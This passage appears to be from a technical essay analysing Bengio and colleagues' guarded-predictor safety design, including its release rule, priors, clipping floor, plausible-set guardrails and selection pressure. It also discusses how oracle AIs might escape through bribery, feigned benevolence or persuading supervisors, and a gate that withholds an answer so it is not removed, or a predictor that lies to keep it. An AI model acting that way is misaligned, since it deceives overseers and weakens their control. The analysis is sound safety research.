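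The safety margin belongs mainly to the policy layer. Suppose designers want the honest posterior for some harm to be below 0.01, and they know the predictor's error is at most 0.002 in 95% of cases. They can then require a reported probability below 0.008. Designers have to choose between 95% and a stricter level such as 99.9%, just as a statistician chooses a significance level. Setting the margin also requires knowing the size of the error, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring the error caused by limited computation to future work.

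They also mention one form of caution inside training, which is to start the network with probabilities near 0.5 so that it is less likely to give very low harm estimates early on. But this would do little for the release rule, which compares two harm estimates. Two estimates near 0.5 hardly differ, so the policy layer would release the answer.

### What the neutral prior has to do

A margin for the predictor's error covers its distance from the honest posterior, but not any error in that posterior that comes from its prior. The statistician Good (1950) wrote in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* that the need for judgment is most conspicuous in the initial probabilities of hypotheses.

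Bengio and colleagues set only weak formal conditions on the prior. It must give every causal model some weight and treat the sources of randomness as independent. They add informally that it should be broad and "epistemically neutral", for example by favouring theories with short descriptions. A prior that favours short descriptions typically halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in its description.

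But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A theory that needs three more bits than its rival in one programming language may need no more in another, which changes its relative weight by a factor of eight. Jeffrey noticed a similar difficulty in the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who treated the probability of a hypothesis on given evidence as a matter of logic. Carnap still had to choose a rule for computing that probability, and he called the choice a practical decision.

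A prior can be called neutral because nobody chose it for the effects the resulting predictor would have, or because it favours no theory without good reason. Many priors can be neutral in the first sense. The claim that the predictor has no stake in outcomes depends only on the first sense, but the harm estimates require something closer to the second.

The symmetry test for training cannot supply it, because the test's result depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues note that if the prior in their random-walk example were certain of one self-confirming set of forecasts, that set would be the honest posterior and would pass the test. The plan that drives the marker to +10 could therefore count as consequence-invariant under a sufficiently lopsided prior.

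The safety theorem relies on the prior even more heavily. It classes a predictor as dangerous according to how much its guarded use would raise the log-odds of harm, calculated from the honest posterior. If the prior gives too little weight to a real hazard and the data do not correct this, the theorem can class a hazardous system as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude this case from their theorems, along with priors and datasets engineered to cause harm.

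### Two priors under the same cutoff

Douglas describes a disagreement in toxicology that shows how much can depend on the prior. One traditional assumption is that every poison has a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm. Research on radiation suggests that some causes of cancer have no threshold, because damage to a single cell can start a tumour. Dioxins seem to promote existing tumours without causing the first mutation, so it is unclear which assumption fits them.

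An invented compound, C, has the same ambiguity. A factory manager asks whether a cheaper filter would keep emissions below a certain low dose. The predictor's answer is 0.95 whichever theory is true. If the system releases the answer, the factory will probably install the filter, and people nearby will receive small doses. The harm event is a cluster of cancers caused by C.

The first prior gives the threshold and no-threshold theories equal weight. The second follows the traditional assumption and puts the odds at 8 to 1 in favour of a threshold. In the only study in the data, 50 rats received the low dose and none developed a tumour because of it. If there is no threshold and the dose gives each rat a 1% chance of a tumour, this result has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If there is a threshold, the result is certain. Bayes' rule then gives the no-threshold theory a probability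 of 0.38 under the first prior and 0.07 under the second.

Suppose the chance of a cancer cluster is 0.001 if the system withholds the answer. Releasing the answer raises that chance by 0.01 if there is no threshold and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The cutoff is a rise of 1 in log-odds.

| | Equal weights | 8 to 1 for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no threshold, after the study | 0.38 | 0.07 |
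| Chance of a cluster if released | 0.0048 | 0.0017 |
| Rise in log-odds | 1.57 | 0.53 |
| Decision | Withhold | Release |

Both predictors are honest in the sense used by Bengio and colleagues. They have the same data and release rule, and differ only in their priors.

With enough evidence, the system would make the same decision under either prior. If about 160 rats received the low dose without a resulting tumour, it would release the answer under the first prior too. A single tumour clearly caused by the dose would rule out the threshold, so the system would withhold the answer under both priors. But such evidence is scarcest for catastrophes that have never happened, which are the most important events to assess when deciding whether to release an answer.

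Averaging the two priors equally gives a rise of 1.13, so the system withholds the answer, but equal weighting is also a choice. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would make the two systems agree too, but it would also withhold other answers. A designer who is especially afraid of cancer could get the same refusal by choosing the first prior or by lowering the cutoff. Anyone reading the release rule would see the lower cutoff, whereas the choice of prior would look like a scientific opinion.

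### How much of the separation survives

The part of the separation that matters most for the argument about goals still holds, because none of these choices requires rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers. Jeffrey's reason for leaving decisions to others also holds, since different users need different thresholds.

Some judgments about harm enter through the prior, the treatment of doubtful records and the share of training devoted to the harm event, so the stronger idea, that all such judgments sit in the policy layer, is wrong. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for every selection step outside the predictor. Douglas's argument is a good reason to audit the earlier choices about the prior, records and training in the same way.

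One response to uncertainty about the prior is to withhold an answer whenever at least one defensible prior would justify withholding it. Jeffrey discussed a similar policy, the minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst case is least bad. He thought it too cautious as a general rule but sensible in some conditions, which nobody had yet specified. The risk of an irreversible catastrophe is plausibly one such condition.

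The policy layer could check some alternative priors without training a new predictor. In the example, it would query the predictor with the second prior for the probability of the no-threshold theory and for the chance of a cancer cluster under each theory. Multiplying the odds of the no-threshold theory by eight raises its probability from 0.07 to 0.38, and combining this with the cluster estimates gives the first prior's rise of 1.57. Bengio and colleagues do not propose this check. It would work only for rival theories that someone had named, and only if the predictor's estimates under each theory were accurate.

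## How the release rule works, step by step

Whatever prior the designers choose, the policy layer treats every answer in the same way. It obtains three numbers from the predictor, does one subtraction and compares the result with a cutoff. Bengio and colleagues set this out in Definitions 5.9 and 5.11 of the 2026 safety paper. Definition 5.9 measures how much a release would raise the risk of harm:

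Δ = [ logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, do(release *q*)) − logit *Q*(*H* | *c*, do(withhold)) ]₊

*Q* is the predictor, *q* is the answer, *H* is the harm event and *c* is the context, meaning whatever the policy layer supplies about the situation. "Logit" is another name for log-odds. The brackets with a plus sign replace a negative result with zero. Definition 5.11 then states the release rule, in which α is the per-answer cutoff:

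output = "no prediction" if Δ ≥ α, otherwise *q*.

### The answer and the two harm estimates

The calculation starts with the answer because the danger can depend on it. Telling a user that change M probably fails may be harmless, even if telling them that it probably works would be harmful. Definition 5.9 takes *q* to be a number that the predictor would still give after that number was made public, while Definition 5.11 uses the predictor's direct answer. The two numbers are the same for a question about biology but can differ for a market forecast. When they differ, the harm check should use whichever number the system would publish.

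The policy layer next asks the predictor for the probability of *H* if the system releases *q*. The context usually includes the question's background and may include earlier queries. Because the predictor keeps no memory, yesterday's question about growing virus V can affect today's harm estimate only if the policy layer puts it in the context.

The same query with "no prediction" in place of *q* gives the other harm estimate, which covers everything that would happen anyway. Suppose the chance of an epidemic is 0.001 if a user learns the answer and 0.0001 otherwise. If the user cannot find the answer anywhere else, releasing it raises the log-odds of an epidemic by 2.30. If the user has a 90% chance of finding it in a textbook, the chance of an epidemic is already 0.00091 without the system's help, and releasing the answer raises the log-odds by only 0.09.

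Both estimates assume that the system treats every other question as usual, so if a dangerous question has two wordings, the decision on one depends on what the predictor predicts for the other. If it predicts that the system will answer the second wording, withholding the answer to the first achieves little, so the rise is small and the policy layer releases the answer. If it predicts a refusal on the second wording, the rise is large and the policy layer withholds the answer. The rule therefore allows the system either to answer both wordings or to refuse both. Designers could remove this ambiguity by treating the two wordings as one question.

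A refusal can also reveal information. If the system releases "probably fails" and withholds "probably works", a user who knows the rule can take "no prediction" as a sign that change M works. A good predictor would include this inference in its estimate for withholding, because withholding causes it. The measured rise would then shrink, and the system might release the answer because a refusal would have revealed nearly as much. The policy layer could avoid this by refusing the question whatever the number turned out to be.

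### The subtraction and the cutoff

An answer that helps a health agency contain an outbreak might halve a small chance of an epidemic. The log-odds of an epidemic would then fall by about 0.69, and the brackets would replace this negative change with zero. The system would release the answer at any positive cutoff, but the reduction would not offset the risk from other answers.

Bengio and colleagues also allow a cutoff of zero. That would withhold every answer, including those that reduce the risk, because Δ is never negative and the rule withholds any answer whose Δ is at or above the cutoff.

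Subtraction removes some of the predictor's errors. If the predictor overstates two small probabilities by a factor of three, the difference in their log-odds hardly changes. But errors in opposite directions add up. If the estimate for release is too low by a factor of 1.5 and the estimate for withholding is too high by the same factor, the measured rise falls short by 0.81, which is more than a cutoff of 0.5.

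This is why Bengio and colleagues want designers to be conservative and set α low. They suggest that future systems could include a separate estimator of the predictor's error, allowing a stricter cutoff where the harm estimates are less reliable.

### Two cases at a cutoff of 0.5

With a cutoff of 0.5, a single answer can multiply the odds of harm by at most about 1.65. The two cases below show how this limit affects rare and common harms differently.

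| | Rare harm | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if withheld | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20% |
| Chance if released | 1 in 100,000 | 25% |
| Log-odds if withheld | −13.816 | −1.386 |
| Log-odds if released | −11.513 | −1.099 |
| Rise | 2.30 | 0.29 |
| Decision | Withhold | Release |

The withheld answer would have raised the probability of harm by 9 in a million, while the released answer raises it by 50,000 in a million. If the harms are equally severe, a designer who wanted to minimize the expected number of them would release the first answer and withhold the second.

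One defence of the rule works only while the harm's baseline probability stays low. The rule applies to a single harm event, so it never compares a rare catastrophe with a common nuisance, and designers can reserve it for catastrophes, where a tenfold increase is alarming even from a low baseline. But suppose *H* is an epidemic of virus V, with a probability of one in a million in a normal year and 20% once an outbreak has begun. The epidemic would be equally harmful in either year, yet during the outbreak a single answer could raise its probability from 20% to 29% and still pass. The rule therefore allows larger absolute increases in risk when the epidemic is already more likely.

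The wording of *H* therefore affects how sensitive the gate is. Suppose the chance of "any epidemic next year" is 20% and the chance of "an epidemic caused by an engineered form of virus V" is one in a million. An answer that adds 9 chances in a million to both raises the log-odds of the narrow event by 2.30 and of the broad one by about 0.00006. If *H* joins several harms with "or", a common harm can also obscure a rise in the probability of a rare one. Designers concerned about several harms would do better to run the rule separately for each and withhold an answer if any rise reaches the cutoff.

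### How a floor can erase the rare case

The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues "clip" probabilities before converting them, which raises anything below a small number ε to ε and lowers anything above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. They require only that ε lie between 0 and 1/2 and don't recommend a value.

The choice of ε can reverse the decision about the rare harm. With ε at one in a million, the rise is still 2.30. With ε at five in a million, the lower estimate moves up to five in a million and the rise shrinks to 0.69, but the system still withholds the answer. With ε at one in 100,000, the two estimates are equal, so the rise is zero and the system releases the answer. The decision changes from withholding to releasing when ε is about six in a million.

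For harms whose probability starts below the floor, ε, the relative rule acts as an absolute limit on the chance of harm. At a cutoff of 0.5, the policy layer withholds an answer only if releasing it would raise that chance to about 1.65 times ε or more. If ε were 0.001, an answer could make a one-in-a-million catastrophe a thousand times more likely, and the measured rise would still be zero.

Some floor may be sensible, because one-in-a-billion estimates are hard to trust and trivial changes in nearly impossible events shouldn't trigger refusals. But ε is then a safety setting and needs as much scrutiny as α.

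The per-answer rule may not need clipping, because the predictor's own estimates are never exactly 0 or 1. Bengio and colleagues introduce clipping in their definition of the system-level risk limit, which uses the honest posterior, and that can reach either value. But their wording covers every log-odds expression, so a developer could reasonably apply the floor to both the rule and the limit. Leaving the floor out of the per-answer rule would preserve the rare case's small probability, provided the predictor reports enough binary digits to express it.

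### What people write and what the predictor learns

People write the description of *H* and the code that selects what goes into the context, and they set the cutoff α and the floor ε. They also write the fallback that follows "no prediction", which might show a standard message or send the question to a human reviewer. The predictor produces the answer and the two harm estimates, which it learned to do in training. Designers can therefore change how much estimated risk the system allows, but they cannot set the estimate for a particular answer.

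People choose the words that define the harm event, and the predictor has to interpret them. Bengio and colleagues expect ambiguity to make the system more cautious. They argue that if one reading of a safety-relevant statement is hazardous, giving that reading some weight makes the system more likely to withhold its answer.

This works well in some cases. Suppose *H* is "a serious outbreak", and the predictor gives equal weight to reading that as at least 100 cases or at least 10,000. Releasing an answer would raise the chance of the smaller outbreak from 0.001 to 0.004 and leave the chance of the larger one at 0.0001. The average chance is 0.00055 without the release and 0.00205 with it, so the rise is 1.32 and the system withholds the answer.

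But a common event under one reading can hide a rare event under another. If the harmless reading has a 20% chance either way and the hazardous one rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the log-odds of the averaged probability rise by only about 0.00005. The hazardous reading does shift the result in the right direction, as Bengio and colleagues claim, but by far too little to matter. Precise wording protects better than relying on the predictor to handle the ambiguity.

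The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Suppose a doctor urgently needs to know whether a drug will neutralize a poison. If *H* covers only epidemics, neither estimate includes the risk that the patient dies, and a small relative increase in epidemic risk is enough to block the answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff needs separate analysis wherever withholding an answer carries its own risks.

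### Audited criteria for every choice

The gate's release decision is one of several choices the policy layer makes. Under Requirement 5.19, explicit, audited criteria must govern every selection step outside the predictor. These steps include the release decision, the choice between forecasts that would each be accurate once published, and any other choice between coherent candidate outputs.

For example, a user might ask whether a bank will fail this month. If the system publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 5%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Bengio and colleagues permit a lowest-harm criterion, which would presumably select 5% if *H* is a banking crisis.

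Other questions have no accurate public answer. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which cuts the true chance from 80% to 20%. Any forecast below 50% is too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. Bengio and colleagues would let the policy layer choose a number as close as possible to the probability that results from publishing it. Here that number is 50%, which is 30 percentage points too high, whereas 80% would be 60 points too high.

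The permitted criteria also include the training objective, calibration on the training data and fixed sets of test questions. A hidden preference for forecasts that keep users coming back would violate the requirement. On a natural reading, a neural network that learned from examples which answers to block, without a stated criterion, would also violate it.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the gate is designed to respond to consequences. They argue that the predictor can still be goal-free because the criterion is outside it and people can inspect it. Whether such a criterion amounts to optimization is a separate question. This requirement does not specify who audits the criterion, how often, or what counts as failing. It also permits criteria that use the predictor's own harm estimates, so an auditor could approve the criterion without learning whether those estimates are right. Bengio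 and colleagues present the requirement as sufficient for their analysis and leave open what every acceptable policy layer would need.

### Consulting the most alarming plausible theory

The release rule averages over theories of the world, whereas the 2024 proposal for screening agents relies on a single alarming theory. Bengio and colleagues published that proposal at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

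The simpler method picks the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. Once the true theory is the most plausible one, the chosen theory's harm estimate is a reliable upper limit on the true theory's estimate. Any other theory is no more plausible than the true one, so the method can pick it only if it predicts at least as much harm.

Before that point the method can fail. Suppose theory A has a weight of 50% and gives a 0.1 chance of harm, theory B has 45% and gives 0.001, and theory C has 5% and gives 0.6. Multiplying each weight by its chance of harm gives 0.05, 0.00045 and 0.03. A's product is the largest, so the method uses A's estimate of 0.1. If C is true, the real chance of harm is six times that estimate.

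Their second method, which does not need independent data, keeps a set of plausible theories and uses the highest harm estimate among them. A theory stays in the set if it holds at least a minimum share of the combined weight of itself and all the more plausible theories. Bengio and colleagues also call this minimum share α, but it is unrelated to the cutoff in the release rule, so "plausibility parameter" is a clearer name. In the example, A has a share of 100%, B has 47% and C has 5%. A plausibility parameter of 0.04 keeps all three theories and gives a harm estimate of 0.6. Raising the parameter to 0.1 drops C and lowers the estimate to 0.1.

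The true theory's weight is provably unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. If the plausibility parameter is less than δ times that starting value, the highest estimate in the set is never below the true chance of harm, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This guarantee makes the rule extremely cautious. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires a parameter below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe might start with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. The set would then have to include so many strange theories that, for almost any action, at least one would probably give grounds for refusal.

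Both methods assume that the true theory is among those considered, and the simpler one also requires the theories to make distinct predictions. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong without the true theory with a fair coin and an observer who considers only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. The observer's beliefs keep swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. The 2026 paper also assumes that at least one correct model is available. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that the paper's models can be programs of any length.

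Keeping a set of theories also helps when the meaning of *H* is uncertain. As long as the records are correct, "*H* means that harm occurred" and "*H* means that someone recorded harm" may fit the data equally well. If the plausibility parameter is small enough, the set will very probably contain both theories. The guardrail can then block an action that would tamper with the records, if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

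### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a gambling machine and learns from the payouts. Their machine had ten arms, each with ten visible yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features paid, and an arm's average payout was the number of paying features it had. Random noise shifted each payout. The agent started by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, updated its beliefs after every turn and favoured arms with higher expected payouts.

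If a payout exceeded a set threshold, the machine exploded, killing the agent and ending the episode. Episodes otherwise lasted up to 25 turns. The threshold was about the average payout of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues meant this to imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

Four guardrails each blocked an arm if the estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a limit *C*. If a guardrail blocked every arm, the episode ended. Bengio and colleagues compared average deaths and rewards over 10,000 episodes at several values of *C*, including 0.1.

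| Harm estimate used | Result |
|---|---|
| True chance, from the hidden list | Almost no deaths at low *C*, many at 0.1 |
| Average over all lists | No deaths at low *C*, frequent deaths at higher *C*, and generally less reward than with the true chance |
| List with the highest product of plausibility and harm | Few deaths and little reward |
| Highest estimate in the plausible set | Depended strongly on the plausibility parameter |

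Even the guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many deaths at a limit of 0.1, because permitted risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying.

With the plausibility parameter near 1, the set contained few theories and the guardrail rarely blocked anything, so deaths were frequent. Blocking fewer actions let the agent earn more reward up to a point, but at a limit of 0.1 it began to die too early to collect it. With the parameter near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, even at higher limits, and both deaths and rewards were low. Intermediate values performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

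In another 10,000 episodes, the agent chose arms at random with no blocking or deaths, so that Bengio and colleagues could compare the plausible-set estimates with the true chances of an explosion. At higher values of the plausibility parameter, the estimates were at least as high as the true chances much more often than the theory guarantees. This good overall record came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the estimates at those settings were usually too low. A test that counts all actions equally can therefore make a guardrail look safe even when it fails on the actions that are most important to block.

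The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious methods to the average. The test was also very favourable, since the agent could calculate its beliefs exactly and the true list was always among the 1,024 it considered. In a realistic setting, the agent would have to search for the most alarming plausible theory at every decision, and Bengio and colleagues expect the plausible set to be much harder to approximate than the ordinary posterior. The 2026 rule avoids this search and needs only two harm queries per answer.

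The bandit guardrails also limited the probability of harm itself, whereas the 2026 rule limits its relative rise. This difference makes averaging less risky for rare harms. Suppose again that one theory, with a weight of 5%, puts the chance of harm at 0.6 while the rest put it at 0.001. The average, about 0.03, would pass a limit of 0.1. But if every theory puts the chance at 0.001 when the system withholds the answer, the log-odds rise by 3.46, so the 2026 rule with a cutoff of 0.5 would withhold it. A weight of 0.11% on that one theory would be enough to trigger a refusal. If the chance of harm were 20% without the answer, and the other theories put it at 20% with the answer too, the required weight would be about 23%.

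## Whether a cutoff on predicted harm is a form of optimization

Developers train the predictor without any reward for good outcomes, then add a rule outside it that blocks answers based on their probable effects. A critic could say that this only moves the optimization from the neural network into the code around it. Whether that is right depends on what the critic means by optimization.

A system *responds to consequences* if a different forecast of the consequences could change what it does. Given the question about change M, such a system might withhold its answer when the estimated risk of an epidemic is too high. A system *chooses the better option* if it values two options and takes the higher-valued one. Here it would weigh the epidemic risk against the value of the answer to a vaccine researcher. A system *searches* if it produces many options and keeps the best. It might generate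 a thousand answers and release the one with the lowest harm estimate.

The release rule depends on predicted consequences. Most fears about optimization are about search, because a wide enough search can find an option that scores well for reasons nobody intended.

### What Bengio and colleagues concede

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the gate is sensitive to outcomes, and in Remark 5.12 of the safety paper they call the guarded predictor "intentionally consequence-sensitive". They see no conflict with consequence-invariant training, because that training applies only to the predictor itself. In Remarks 5.20 and 3.40, they also accept that the policy layer may favour the safer of several forecasts and that a system calling on an untrusted agent may be agentic as a whole.

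Bengio went further in his interview with 80,000 Hours, calling the guardrail "a kind of agentic thing". He said it makes a yes-or-no decision and has a single goal, to avoid dangerous actions. He also said the cutoff is a normative choice for society to make and depends on the kind of harm.

Both sides therefore agree that the guarded system acts on predicted harm. An explicit criterion is easier to audit than a goal inside the network, but that does not show how much the gate can influence events.

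### Judging the whole system

An older line of research judges a question-answering AI, or oracle, by everything its answers lead to. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that oracles may be safer than other kinds of advanced AI. The usual reason is that an oracle can affect the world only through its user.

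That one route may be enough to cause trouble. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) cites the 2012 paper for ways an oracle might get free, including bribery, feigned benevolence and answers that subtly change the world until someone releases it. It also mentions informal experiments in which people playing the oracle tried to talk a supervisor into letting it out and succeeded surprisingly often. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) adds that a larger AI system might exploit a limited oracle's flaws to manipulate the user.

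Bengio and colleagues say that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, while they want to train a model that is unlikely to develop preferences. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a scheming oracle, but it does not cover a policy layer that searches, because a search can find a harmful answer even if nothing in the system wants one. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* assumes, pessimistically, that at least one possible output would eventually lead to the oracle's release. If so, the guarded predictor's safety depends on how likely the whole system is to produce such an output.

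A different objection is that people will change the system. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern argues that "tool AIs", which only classify or predict while humans approve and carry out every action, will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents trained by reinforcement learning. He reasons that every problem is at bottom a reinforcement learning problem. If he is right, a company that owns a good predictor will always have a commercial reason to add search to it.

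80,000 Hours raised a similar worry with Bengio, that an oracle learns less because it cannot run experiments. He replied that a good predictor can estimate how much information an experiment would provide. An agent built on top of the predictor could choose informative experiments, and the guardrail could reject harmful ones. His answer keeps the predictor free of goals but concedes much of Gwern's point, because the added ability comes from a system that selects actions.

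The essay *Tools want to become agents* describes how asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available could lead to the same result. The AI is itself one of those resources and may be unusually effective, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. This argument applies to systems that search for the best plan. A predictor that rates one plan at a time does not search, but a policy layer would be searching if it sent the predictor ten thousand plans and kept the highest-rated one.

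### A cutoff as a choice between two values

Some cutoffs are equivalent to choosing the better of two options. Suppose releasing an answer brings a benefit *b*, and the harm event would cause a loss *L*. Let *p*₁ be the chance of harm if the system releases the answer and *p*₀ the chance if it withholds it. Releasing is worth *b* − *Lp*₁ on average, and withholding is worth −*Lp*₀. Releasing is therefore better when

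*p*₁ − *p*₀ < *b*/*L*.

A rule that withholds an answer when it would raise the probability of harm by a fixed amount makes the same decisions as someone who weighs the added expected harm against the answer's benefit. If the harm is an epidemic and the cutoff is a rise of 0.0001, the rule amounts to counting an epidemic as 10,000 times as bad as the answer is good. An answer that raises the chance of an epidemic from 0.0001 to 0.001 then adds expected harm equal to 9 times its benefit, so the system withholds it. If withholding carries no risk, the rule is simply a limit on the chance of harm from answering.

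Engineers know a version of this result as Chow's reject rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognize printed characters. A classifier that may decline to label an image minimizes its average loss by declining whenever its chance of error exceeds the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error. A classifier with this cutoff behaves as though it were maximizing expected value over two options, labeling and declining, even if its designer intended only a safety limit.

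A critic who calls a limit on absolute risk a form of optimization is right if optimization means choosing the better option. The designer sets the ratio *b*/*L* by setting the cutoff, even if no one writes it down.

### Why the log-odds rule has no fixed price for harm

The actual release rule does not fit this pattern. At a cutoff of 0.5, it withholds an answer that raises a one-in-a-million risk by 0.000009 and releases one that raises a 20% risk by 0.05. A system that maximized expected value would withhold the first answer only if *b*/*L* were at most 0.000009, and would release the second only if *b*/*L* were at least 0.05. No single value of *b*/*L* satisfies both conditions.

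The rule behaves as if the loss from harm depended on how likely the harm already was. For any starting probability, a cutoff of 0.5 limits how far the probability can rise. Dividing 1 by that maximum rise gives the loss at which someone maximizing expected value would set the same cutoff.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Largest rise allowed | Implied loss, as a multiple of the answer's benefit |
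|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00000065 | 1,500,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.00065 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 0.092 | 11 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 8 |
| 90% | 0.037 | 27 |

Being likely does not make an epidemic less severe, so severity cannot explain why the implied loss falls from 1.5 million to 8 and then rises again.

However, the cutoff rule does maximize a score, because it makes the same decisions as a system that gains 0.5 points for each answer it releases and loses one point for each unit by which the log-odds of harm rise. This score trades answers against log-odds at a fixed rate, which is different from maximizing expected value. Expected value gives the same weight to every one-in-a-million increase in the probability of harm, while the effect of that increase on the log-odds depends on the starting probability.

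Almost any rule can be described as maximizing some score, such as one that rewards following the rule, so this description is little help in judging whether a rule is dangerous. A gate that only responds to predicted consequences can also act as if it were protecting itself. Suppose an operator asks whether the system would run faster without its gate. The true answer is yes, but the predictor estimates that hearing it would lead the operator to remove the gate, doubling a small chance of an epidemic. This raises the log-odds of an epidemic by 0.69, which exceeds a cutoff of 0.5, so the gate withholds the answer.

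The gate can only withhold answers, and it does so without a hidden goal. A predictor trained to avoid harm could instead give the operator a false reason to keep the gate. Designers could make the withheld answers available by letting operators query the predictor directly. The example still supports the view that safety depends on the whole system, because an auditor who examined only the predictor would find nothing wrong.

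### How far four rules can push an answer

A more useful measure of optimization is how much more likely a rule can make a particular answer. Suppose the system can produce different answers to the same question, for instance because the Explainer samples different supporting statements each time. Let *D*(*a*) be the chance that one draw produces answer *a*. The selection pressure on *a* is the chance that the system releases *a*, divided by *D*(*a*).

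With a *single veto*, the system draws one answer and either releases it or returns "no prediction". It can release *a* only if it draws *a* and *a* passes, so the chance of releasing *a* is at most *D*(*a*). The only output the rule makes more likely is "no prediction".

A designer who dislikes refusals might have the system *redraw until an answer passes*. If a share *r* of draws pass, the system releases a passing answer *a* on the first draw with probability *D*(*a*), on the second with probability (1 − *r*)*D*(*a*), and so on. The total is

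*D*(*a*) × [1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …] = *D*(*a*)/*r*.

If one draw in five passes, each passing answer becomes five times as likely.

The system could also *pick at random from the safest-looking fraction f* of possible answers. Each answer in that group then has a probability of *D*(*a*)/*f*, and all other answers have probability zero. Finally, it could draw *n* answers and *release the one that looks safest*. It can release *a* only if *a* is among the *n* draws, and the chance of that is at most *n* × *D*(*a*), however the system ranks the answers.

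| Rule | Largest possible increase in an answer's probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single veto | None | None |
| Redraw until one passes | 1/*r* | 5 times, if 20% pass |
| Pick from the safest-looking fraction | 1/*f* | 100 times, for the top 1% |
| Pick the safest-looking of several | *n* | 1,000 times, for 1,000 draws |

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *f* of actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a milder alternative to an AI that always takes the highest-scoring action. To illustrate the problem with such an AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of one told to make money on the stock market. If its score ignores whether it causes a crash, the best-scoring plan may cause one. A quantilizer can still choose such a plan, but is at most 1/*f* times as likely to do so as an AI that picks from the original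 distribution of actions.

The same limit applies to the average harm from anything the score leaves out. If ordinary actions cause an average of 0.001 units of unmeasured harm, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% causes an average of at most 0.1. Taylor also proved, as *when to use quantilization* explains, that sampling from the top fraction achieves the highest average score if no action may become more than a set number of times as likely as it is among ordinary actions.

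A quantilizer still optimizes, but only to a limited degree. Narrowing the options by a factor of 1,000 is roughly equivalent to halving them ten times. The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on the quality of the original distribution. Nearly all of an honest predictor's answers to a hazardous question may be hazardous, in which case sampling from the top 1% gives no protection and the system would still need a veto.

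The release rule in Definition 5.11 is a single veto, so it does not optimize in the sense of searching. It can still change the mix of answers people see. If only a fifth of answers pass, a type of answer that always passes goes from 1% of the original answers to 5% of the released ones. A user who rewords a refused question until an answer passes adds the repeated sampling that the rule itself does not do.

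Requirement 5.19 leaves more room for optimization than the release rule does. It lets the policy layer choose among "internally coherent candidate outputs" by an audited criterion, such as a low harm estimate, but sets no limit on the number of candidates, so a system that compared a million of them could comply. A limit on selection pressure would restrict this, and an auditor could check it from a log of how many candidates the policy layer drew.

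### Why a wider search finds underestimated harm

An answer can get a low harm estimate because it is harmless or because the estimate is wrong. A single veto lets some of the wrongly scored answers through without selecting for them. A search for the lowest estimate in effect selects for them, because a large error can put a harmful answer's estimate below a harmless one's.

Suppose that 90% of the possible answers to a question raise the log-odds of harm by 0.2 and another 9.9% raise them by 2, and that the predictor estimates both increases correctly. The remaining 0.1%, the missed hazards, also raise the log-odds by 2, but the predictor estimates no increase. The table compares the four rules, using the cutoff of 0.5 for the veto and the redrawing. The averages cover only answers that the system releases.

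| Rule | Chance of releasing a missed hazard | Average estimated rise | Average true rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single veto | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Redraw until one passes | 0.11% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pick from the safest-looking 1% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Pick the safest-looking of 1,000 | 63% | 0.07 | 1.34 |

All four rules block almost all the hazards that the predictor recognizes. With wider searches, the estimated rise for the released answers falls from 0.20 to 0.07, while the true rise increases from 0.20 to 1.34. Someone who monitored only the harm estimates would conclude that the search was working.

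Redrawing is much riskier when nearly all honest answers are dangerous than in this example, where most answers pass. Suppose most draws put the probability that change M works near 0.69, and the gate blocks them all. One draw in 1,000 relies on an odd set of supporting statements and gives 0.2, which passes because it would discourage anyone from trying the change. A system that redraws will eventually release 0.2. The user then gets a false answer, even though the predictor was honest, because the system discarded the accurate ones. If the system had stopped after the first veto, the user would almost always have received "no prediction".

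If the policy layer ranks answers by the measured rise, the brackets in Definition 5.9 offer some protection, because all answers that do not appear to raise the risk score zero. If half of all draws score zero and the policy layer breaks ties at random, no answer can become more than twice as likely, even after a million draws. But Requirement 5.19 also permits ranking by the predicted probability of harm itself, which has no such floor.

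### When an imperfect harm event is good enough

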